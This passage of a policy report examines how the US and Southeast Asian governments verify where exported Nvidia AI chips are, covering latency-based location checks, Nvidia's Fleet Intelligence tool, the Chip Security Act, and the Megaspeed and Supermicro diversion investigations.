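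The escort arrangement could easily recur in an AI data center. An operator in Malaysia might employ only vetted local technicians who take instructions from an engineering firm in Shenzhen. Its staff list, badge records and login records would look normal, but the firm could still have a technician raise a customer's quota or remove a rack from the inventory. It is unclear whether the remote-access rule would cover the firm, because it would be running the machines for someone else, not renting them.

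An assessor could look for this by sampling administrators' changes and tracing each one through tickets and chat messages to the person who wrote it. Microsoft's sessions began with a ticket and took place on Teams, so there was something to trace. If someone in Shenzhen gives the instruction by phone, the records will show only the technician.

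## Checking where a chip is: Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

An assessor gets staff lists and login records from the operator but can roughly check a chip's location from outside. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to respond limits how far away it can be. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require many foreign cloud companies to run software that reports where their chips are. Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. The act was not yet law in early December, and Nvidia had not said when its requirement would start.

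### Measuring distance by the time a reply takes

The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The server uses the signature to identify the chip and notes how long the reply took.

The signal has to travel out and back, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

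distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels more slowly in optical fiber, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km. A cautious regulator would use 1,500 km, because radio and satellite links can carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the chip cannot sign a number it hasn't received. Suppose a smuggler moves a server from Johor, in southern Malaysia, to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer in Johor to relay messages. When a checking server in Singapore sends a number to be signed, the small computer has to forward it to Shenzhen and wait for the answer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the reply takes at least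 17 ms, while a chip in Johor could reply in one or two. The same trick would fool a website that guesses a visitor's location from their internet address, because the small computer's address would be Malaysian.

Errors therefore affect honest operators with slow connections. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 300 km from Singapore, and a straight fiber would allow a reply in about 3 ms, but real cables take detours. If the reply takes 8 ms, the speed of light means the chip can be at most 1,200 km away. That still rules out mainland China and Hainan, the Chinese island about 2,000 km from Singapore. Ruling out China is much harder in Hanoi, because the border is less than 150 km away. A server there would need a reply within about one millisecond, which leaves almost no time for network delays.

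Signing takes time too, and every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, so a signature that takes 20 ms adds 3,000 km. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but then a chip that signed faster than usual would look nearer than it was. Cryptographers have designed "distance-bounding" protocols to avoid this problem. The chip and the server first agree on a secret, then the chip answers the timed challenge with a very simple calculation and signs a record of the exchange after the timing ends. Chipmakers would have to support such a protocol in the chip's firmware, its built-in software.

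Using several servers narrows the possible area, because the chip must be within every server's distance limit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fiber makes a round trip over that distance in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy would usually identify the country, but it would not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, Malaysia, about a kilometer away across a strait. It also would not reveal that an operator had sold its servers to a neighboring company.

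### What the method assumes about keys and servers

This kind of signed reply is a simple form of remote attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or state. The signature is useful only while the key stays inside the chip. If someone copies the key, a computer in Singapore can reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen, and the response time will make the chip appear to be in Singapore. Attackers would probably have to open and study each chip in a laboratory to get its key, which would be expensive for thousands of chips. A firmware flaw that exposed keys remotely would be far more serious.

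The checker also has to trust whoever keeps the records that connect keys to chips, which for Nvidia's chips is Nvidia. Intel offers a service that can itself check signed evidence from Nvidia chips, but the service still relies on Nvidia for the expected values and the status of the chips' certificates.

The servers matter as much as the keys. If a server that BIS believes is in Singapore is really in Guangzhou, chips in Guangzhou will pass the location check. BIS could detect this by having the servers time one another's replies, since a server in Guangzhou couldn't answer one in Singapore within a millisecond. The chip's operator should not run the servers.

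Finally, a location check works only if the chip is switched on and connected. Chips in crates, such as the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong warehouses, cannot reply. A missing reply might mean theft, a repair or a power cut. A regulator therefore needs a rule on how long a chip may go without replying before the operator has to explain why.

### What Nvidia has documented

Nvidia's tool is called Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, TechInformed relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in, partly from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. PC Gamer, citing the same report, said the software would use the chips' confidential computing features. That month, Nvidia described the service as opt-in software that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of chips.

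In May 2026, Nvidia made the service generally available for free. A small program on each server, called an agent, collects data such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can read the server's settings but cannot change them. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects.

The agent also collects measurements of each chip's firmware and configuration. The chip signs them with its own certificate, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail. This check, called attestation, runs daily or whenever the customer requests it, and works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but does not offer attestation for them. Nvidia could perhaps fill this gap with software, since Briefly's *Nvidia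 developing new service to track GPU health, location*, a news aggregator's summary, reported that the planned location checks would use security features present since Hopper.

Customers can download an inventory of their chips. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists what the inventory can contain, and some entries are much stronger evidence than others.

| Entry | Where it comes from | Value as evidence |
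|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and chip IDs | The agent on the server | Useful, but an operator might alter the agent |
| Result of the integrity check | The chip's signature, which Nvidia verifies | Strong evidence that a genuine chip answered; not available for Hopper |
| Public internet address | The server's network connection | Weak, because traffic can pass through another country |
| Country, city and coordinates | Nvidia does not explain this | Unknown |
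| Dates when a machine joined and left | Nvidia's service | Good for finding gaps, if the operator enrolled the machine at all |

The row on coordinates matters most. If Nvidia calculates them from timed, signed replies, they would be very hard for a smuggler to fake. If it looks them up from the internet address, the small computer in Johor would be enough to fake them. Nvidia's *Architecture*, the technical description of the agent, does not mention timing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool does use communication delay. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

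Nvidia's documentation also shows that each chip's signed evidence covers its identity and firmware but not its location, which comes from another source. Customers can ask Nvidia to sign the whole inventory, which would stop them from editing it before giving it to BIS but would not make the coordinates more accurate. The documentation gives no accuracy figure, and no independent test of the tool is known. CSET's 20-mile estimate is for location verification in general.

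Later versions made the records somewhat harder to manipulate. Customers assigned machines to sites by hand under Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, but the agent has done this automatically since version 1.4.1, according to Nvidia's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*. Inventory reports keep machines that the service removes automatically after a long time offline. Nvidia also fixed a fault that had produced duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 chips, which an auditor might reasonably have taken as a sign of fraud.

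Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days by default, but the EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years. Operators that want to use the inventory as evidence would need to extend the retention period, if the software allows a long enough one, or regularly save signed copies.

### Who has to run the software, and who sees the results

Nvidia's November announcement made the optional service a requirement for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies whose main business is renting out computing power on AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that month that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's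 *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is about a fifth of the number in the planned UAE deal. Nvidia has not said how many of the covered chips are outside the United States.

The customer's authorized staff see the results on a dashboard, and Nvidia also receives the data because it hosts the service. BIS does not appear to have a live view. According to Infobae, customers would use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location during BIS audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* instead describes Nvidia doing the verifying during BIS inspections. The difference matters because an operator with something to hide would prefer to choose which report to give BIS.

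The tool's biggest limitation is that operators install it themselves. A smuggler has no reason to enroll a stolen server, and a buyer could enroll 600 chips out of 1,000. Nvidia could catch this by comparing its sales records with the enrolled chips:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips enrolled

To make this comparison, Nvidia would need serial numbers from the distributors and server makers that sell many of its chips. The company has not announced such a plan, but the comparison would probably reveal more than the coordinates would, because it would cover the chips whose owners never installed the software.

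### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the act in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version, according to The Tribune's *U.S. lawmakers move to stop China from stealing advanced AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, it had three main provisions:

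- The Commerce Department would have to require a way of verifying the location of advanced AI chips.
- Chipmakers would have to report credible information that their products had been diverted.
- The department would have to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

The bill would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals based on timed messages, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. It therefore does not appear to require network timing. A company attestation is a written promise, which is much weaker than a chip's signed reply. If the Commerce Department accepted a letter from each operator, the act would add little to the certificates that BIS already collects. If the department required timed replies from every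 chip, chipmakers might have to change their firmware.

In November 2026, supporters pressed Congress to include the act in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The Senate's version already contained it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

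According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3 to put the act in the final defense package. Her unnamed sources said the text had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act's chances were good. Eastland wrote that the mechanism could be either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and that it had to be able to "prevent diversion". Timing checks can't do that by themselves because they detect a move only after it has happened, though they might deter a buyer that expected to be caught.

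### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted differently in private technical discussions, telling him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

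Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for software that reports a location, and weakens the association's claim that tracking might be infeasible. The association's word "untested" is more reasonable, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may not have been tried against a smuggler with engineers. Nvidia could settle this fairly cheaply with a public test in which outside researchers put chips in several countries, route their traffic through others, and record how often the tool reports the wrong country.

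Supporters also gained an argument when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to an account by Representative Meeks reported in The Business Times. Huang had previously said there was no evidence of diversion.

### Back doors

China's cybersecurity agency asked Nvidia whether its products contained back doors (hidden ways into a system) that could give the United States access, and Nvidia strongly denied it, according to The Decoder. The questions concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. In December 2025, Nvidia said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, back doors or kill switches, which are ways to turn a system off remotely.

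A timed check doesn't require a back door or a kill switch, because the chip can sign a number and send it back without accepting commands or revealing what it is computing. American officials would learn very little from checking an H20 sold legally to a company in China, since they already expect the chip to be there. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia could not use Fleet Intelligence to switch off smuggled chips, even if it found them in China.

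The Chinese agency's worry is more reasonable if it is about future rules. If the United States required chips to prove their location before suppliers renewed their license keys, the two functions, each harmless alone, would together work as a kill switch. Foreign buyers have also seen terms change quickly. In less than a year, Nvidia went from calling its tool opt-in to requiring it for some of them.

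Fleet Intelligence raises a privacy problem that a simple timing check would not. Nvidia receives detailed readings of how hard each chip is working, which could reveal when a company is training a large model. Nvidia also invests in cloud companies that compete with some of its customers. Publishing the agent's code lets customers see what leaves their servers, but not what Nvidia does with the data. A system that checked only location would send just the signed replies, and a government or an independent body could run the servers that receive them.

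### Customer trust and cost

A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that tracking rules would drive buyers away. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

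The satellite case is good evidence that customers leave when every purchase requires a slow and uncertain license. A daily check that runs in the background is a much smaller burden. Huawei's growth is weaker evidence, because it happened in China before the United States required any chip to report its location, and while Beijing was pushing companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, a Gulf or Southeast Asian government might refuse to let an American company monitor its national computing center, however little data the company collected, though it might accept monitoring more readily if that spared it a long wait for a license.

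Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would install the software if it helped customers get approved. He was more concerned about the licenses required under the remote-access rule, which were adding a layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks.

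Running the checks should be cheap. Checking 100,000 chips once a day means a little more than one check per second, which a single ordinary server could handle. A real system would need servers in many countries, people to guard them, and staff to follow up on chips that don't respond, and the follow-up would probably cost the most. If 1% of 10,000 chips are off for repairs on any given day, 100 chips won't respond, and an operator could hide 50 stolen ones among them for a while. Requiring the operator to account for any chip that hasn't responded for two weeks, with repair records or a photograph of the serial number, would shorten that time.

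### Compared with inventories and site visits

| Method | What it can establish | Speed | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed, signed replies | A genuine chip is within a certain distance of a server | Daily or faster | Copy the chip's key, or keep the chip offline and invent a repair |
| Inventory that the operator compiles by hand | Which chips the operator claims to have | Usually twice a year, under the old VEU program | Leave missing chips on the list |
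| Automatic inventory without signatures | Which serial numbers the servers report | Continuous | Alter the software that reports them |
| Site visit | The chips an inspector looked at are in the building that day | Weeks or months to arrange | Move chips in for the visit and out again afterwards |

Inspectors can check serial numbers even when chips are switched off, such as in a warehouse, while a timing check needs a working server and a network connection. But serial number labels are easy to copy or to leave on an empty case.

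A site visit is the only method in the table that lets an official talk to the staff, check whether the building has enough power for the equipment it is supposed to hold, and see whether any racks are empty. It is also slow. One hundred thousand chips fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, and an inspector who spent two minutes on each would need more than 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, not counting travel. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that servers were diverted despite inspections.

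Nvidia plans to continue its own visits alongside the software. Visits and software work best together if the software's results guide which sites are visited. For example, if BIS could visit 20 of 500 data centers a year and picked them at random, a site that was hiding something would have a 4% chance of a visit that year. If timed checks showed that 15 sites had chips that replied too slowly or didn't respond for no known reason, BIS could visit all 15 and choose five others at random. It should keep some random visits, because an operator that had learned to fool the software could otherwise avoid inspection.

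Inspectors could also test the software during a visit. They could unplug a server and check whether the service detected it, or pick a chip from a rack and have it sign a new random number while they watched. If the signed reply matched the serial number on the chip's label, the inspector would know that the chip, its key and its record matched. BIS could do this with 30 servers in an afternoon. Hopper chips would need a separate program, because Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for them.

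Like the location checks G42 plans, these methods don't show who is using the chips, so BIS would still need the customer checks that the remote-access rule calls for.

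## Megaspeed: what inspections of a chip buyer could show

Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia's location software came too late to settle what happened to the chips, so officials have had to trace them through records, interviews and visits. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, Singapore's police and customs opened their own in February 2025, and Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was checking for illegal reexports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By early December 2026, BIS had put the company on the Entity List, but no government had announced charges against it.

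### The company and its purchases

Megaspeed registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, a name it shared with a Shenzhen gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023, according to International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International*. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) told the Secretary of Commerce in an October letter that Megaspeed was a spin-off of a company owned by the Chinese government. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

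Megaspeed's registered owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023 with the same office address, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. HeadTopics is an aggregator, and its article draws on Reuters and business filings. The headquarters requirement depends on the ultimate parent, so a supplier would also have needed to know who ultimately owned Swiftdata.

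Chinese money also reached the group through a loan. In 2024, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, which pledged its entire business as collateral, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The loan doesn't make Alibaba the parent, but if Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took over its servers, that would be a transfer to a Chinese-owned company and would need a license.

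In October 2025, the New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly $2 billion, and the Wall Street Journal later put them above $4 billion. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported by November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 15,000 servers, or 120,000 chips. The actual number of chips is probably lower, because the imports may have included networking equipment.

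Megaspeed's accounts support the general scale of its hardware purchases. HeadTopics reports that the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investment in 2024. Megaspeed may have bought the hardware on credit or recorded the spending under another heading. The source of the money could matter legally, because BIS now says that chips a Chinese company paid for count as sent "for" that company.

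### Two allegations that need different evidence

Politico reported accusations that Megaspeed used subsidiaries to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors to China, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Inquisitr also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for chips destined for Chinese companies. Orders alone don't show that chips entered China, because ordered chips may not be delivered and Chinese companies can receive them in other countries.

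The other allegation is that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them. Cherney of Reuters wrote in October 2025 that the New York Times had described chips in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. In 2025, before the remote-access rule, an inspector who found every chip present in a Johor server hall and in use by Chinese customers might have concluded that Megaspeed had done nothing wrong.

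US officials became suspicious of Megaspeed because it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. For example, 15,000 eight-chip servers would need roughly 150 megawatts. If a buyer with that many servers had disclosed halls for only 50 megawatts, the rest could be in storage, in undisclosed halls, or in another country. Such a gap justifies a visit but doesn't show which explanation is right.

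| Check | When | What it could establish | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's request for Nvidia's sales records | May 2025 | What Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, directly or through others | Where the chips went after delivery |
| BIS end-use check in Singapore | June 24, 2025 | What the company's staff and records claimed, and which chips were present | Customers missing from the records; anything that moved later |
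| Singapore's police and customs inquiry | Since February 2025 | Whether someone lied in Singapore about where servers were going | The true destination, without foreign records |
| Malaysian ministry's visits to halls that Speedmatrix rents | Routine | That Speedmatrix had equipment there | Whether every imported chip was there, and who was renting it |
| Inventory by a US law firm that Megaspeed hired | Announced November 2026 | Which chips the company has now | Where they were a year earlier, unless old records survive |

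### How a BIS end-use check works

BIS can check a buyer before it grants a license (a pre-license check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). In a post-shipment verification, officials start with the exporter's paperwork, which names the goods, the buyer and the declared address. They visit the buyer, compare the goods' serial numbers with those in the paperwork, and ask what the goods are for and who else can use them. If the answers are poor or the goods are missing, BIS can refuse later licenses, restrict the company or open an investigation.

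American officials have no police powers abroad, so they need both the buyer's consent and the host government's cooperation to inspect a site. US law can't oblige Singapore or Malaysia to admit them, but BIS can penalize companies it cannot check. Under an October 2022 policy, a company whose government blocks a check for 60 days goes on the Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving it to the Entity List. When BIS added 32 foreign parties to the Entity List in September 2025, its reasons included evasion of end-use checks, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces Addition Of 32 Entities To The Entity List* (2025).

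That threat works best on a company that has something to hide but still wants American goods. It works less well on a smuggler who can abandon one company and register another. BIS also has to divide its officers' time among all the goods it controls, and chips are only a small part of those. Malaysia alone has at least 55 operating data centers. An official who spent a week on each, including the arrangements and the report, would need more than a year to visit them all.

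### The check of June 24, 2025

BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out the check together and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on November 16, 2026 (summarized in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation*, 2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments did not say what the check had found.

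Singapore's account differs a little. Its Ministry of Home Affairs said that Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, was present for the BIS check, and that the police interviewed her the same day for their own inquiry. The ministry added that Singapore first learned of US interest in the company through the check (The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026)). The US and Singapore had therefore been investigating the same buyer separately for four months.

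Officials at Megaspeed's Singapore office could have read contracts and questioned managers, but the servers they most needed to count were probably in another country. According to the ministry, the companies in the Singaporean inquiry had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without the servers entering the Singapore market.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with US "inspections", in the plural, so BIS may have visited data halls in Malaysia as well. The company has not disclosed what BIS examined, how many chips it owns or which models they are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Even if BIS had counted every chip, Speedmatrix could have shipped servers out the following week.

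The interview also raised the question of who ran the company. Huang's formal posts as director and managing director ended in November 2023, but the US statement described her as chief executive at the time of the check. Singapore's police concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to downplay her role, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over the server declarations. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Anyone relying on the company register would have missed this problem, because a register lists people who hold formal posts and may omit others who give instructions.

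### What Nvidia and the server makers could see

A supplier has some advantages over an inspector. It has the serial numbers, its engineers can recognize a genuine server, and its contract can give it the right to visit. It can also refuse to sell without proving anything in court. But it loses money if it finds a problem with a large customer.

Suppliers were checking some buyers before Megaspeed became a public issue. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a December 2024 report by The Information that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. It is unclear whether Megaspeed was among those customers. An engineer who knows that a buyer received 500 servers can check whether they are still there by counting them, reading the labels and asking for repair records for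 any that are missing, but would have no reason to look at the accounts of the people renting the servers.

Megaspeed belonged to Nvidia's cloud partner program, through which Nvidia deals with renters. Partners have to supply some KYC information and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That limit is just below BIS's 50% test, but staying under it doesn't protect a partner under the remote-access rule. If Megaspeed had 120,000 chips and rented 49% of them to Chinese companies, the rented chips' aggregate TPP would be more than 75 times the 12 million limit, even if all the chips were H100s.

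Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its records. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who doubted the review of H200 sales, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after that. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article critical of the department on a conservative news site, reports that he has asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian subsidiary.

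One record supports his concern. According to The Business Times' Chinese-language report, the business data company Sayari lists a shipment of Nvidia GPU baseboards, the circuit boards that hold a server's chips, as reaching Speedmatrix on November 18, 2025. The boards could have been replacements for faulty ones, or part of an order that a reseller had filled from stock. Nvidia's ban was also a private decision, so a server maker that checked only government lists would have found nothing against Megaspeed and would not have known about the ban unless Nvidia had told it.

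Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked on CNBC whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to avoid selling to shell companies. Nvidia says it has since formed a committee to oversee trade compliance.

### What Singapore can prosecute

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending an Nvidia chip to China does not by itself break Singaporean law, but lying to get the chip can. In a separate server case, prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Two of them had allegedly told a supplier that the servers would go only to the authorized end users.

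In Singapore, a false end-user statement gives the police a crime to investigate, so these statements are useful even when they are poor evidence of where a chip is. That separate case now covers five individuals and six companies. Its newest charges concern 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia International, a Singapore supplier, between May 2024 and February 2025.

In the Megaspeed inquiry, the police want to know whether servers declared for Malaysia continued to another country. To prove that a declaration was false, they have to show where the servers went, and the evidence for that is abroad. The minister said in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

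Singapore asked American officials in July 2025 to help get records from Supermicro, which had supplied servers, and has repeated the request several times since September. It says that Supermicro's cooperation was limited and that the United States has provided little help. *MHA*, a report in Singapore's Malay-language newspaper Berita Harian, links the shortage of evidence against Huang to this lack of foreign information. The finding that the evidence was insufficient therefore does little to establish where the servers are.

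The police inquiry into Megaspeed and six individuals continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began, so they will be harder to question or bring to trial.

### Malaysia's visits and its planned disclosure law

Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. This requirement helps officials punish smugglers they catch, but smugglers are unlikely to apply for permits. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18, 2026, that he had received no evidence of illegal reexports and would need to see shipping manifests before acting, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Smugglers would probably mislabel the servers on those manifests.

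Johari said on November 12 that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. The next day, his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips had left Malaysia. It also denied that its earlier visits had cleared the company, describing them as "part of its regular monitoring of the data centre sector", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country.

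Speedmatrix brings its own servers into halls that it rents from other companies. This arrangement, called colocation, weakens a data center's usual controls. Guards at the exit are there to prevent theft, which doesn't cover a tenant removing its own servers. The landlord can see how much power the tenant uses but may know nothing about its customers. A landlord could close part of this gap with lease terms that let it hold controlled servers until the tenant shows an export permit or a Malaysian delivery address, and record the serial numbers at the gate.

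The government now wants more information from the whole industry. Under the law it is planning, companies would have to disclose:

- who operates each data center and where it is
- how many controlled chips they import
- how much electricity the site uses
- who its very large cloud customers are

Data centers would have to declare only chips under US export controls, Johari told The Star, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. In late November, the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Operators had never had to provide these details, and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves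 the Chinese market.

Electricity use is a crude way to count chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and a B200 of 1,000, so chips drawing 7 megawatts could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and chips often draw less than their rating. Electricity data is more useful for spotting missing or unused chips. If a tenant declares 10,000 H100s and its hall uses 2 megawatts for six months, most of the chips are idle, in storage or gone, and officials have reason to inspect that hall.

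The minister has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips legally and then smuggled them abroad. He has not said whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections. Without serial numbers, a tenant could declare 1,000 chips, sell 200 and replace them with chips borrowed from another site before an inspection. Malaysia has offered to tell US officials which facilities hold particular chips, but it could not do so reliably if its records listed only quantities.

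### The Entity List, 17 months after the check

BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex, to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, citing a risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorized users. BIS will now presume that it should deny any license to supply them, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted controlled chips, and promised to challenge the listing.

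The listing does not prove diversion. According to a September 2025 Federal Register notice, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. The committee needs less evidence than a criminal court would, which makes the delay harder to explain. Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months and that Commerce "has the pen". The joint statement of November 16 did not mention the Entity List. RedState, citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department at one point asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. A pause can protect a criminal case, since a public listing warns the suspects. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case, and Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

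McGuire argues that the listing has almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan and BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends the list to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers that the worldwide rule on foreign-made advanced chips already covers them. That seems right for the advanced chips at issue, and the omission matters more for weaker foreign-made chips. For advanced chips, the listing's main effect is that BIS will probably refuse a license it might have granted under the new Southeast Asian requirement.

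The listing doesn't remove any chip that Megaspeed already has, though spare parts from the United States will be harder to get. Since November, Megaspeed can no longer admit inspectors to avoid being listed, only in the hope of getting off the list. Its chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, says the company "welcomes appropriate government scrutiny", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The law firm's inventory would be the obvious evidence for an appeal, but Megaspeed is paying for it and can choose whether to publish it, so BIS would have reason to check a sample of the serial numbers itself.

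Singapore and the United States are discussing a way to share information so that American officials can enforce their own rules, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Four sets of records would do much to settle the smuggling allegation: the suppliers' serial numbers, Singapore's export declarations, Malaysia's import records and a count of the racks. A server that appears in the first three but not in the rack count needs an explanation. American companies hold the serial numbers, and Wong said that "not all" of the information Singapore had requested had been provided.

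## The Supermicro prosecution and audits ordered after violations

No government had charged Megaspeed by early December 2026, but US prosecutors had brought a large criminal case over servers from Supermicro, the California manufacturer whose records Singapore wanted for its Megaspeed inquiry. On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Supermicro co-founder and two other men of conspiring to send the company's servers to China without licenses. One of the three pleaded guilty in October. Supermicro is not a defendant.

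BIS can also settle with a company that has broken the rules and order it to audit itself. It did this with two suppliers to the chip industry, Cadence in 2025 and Applied Materials in 2026.

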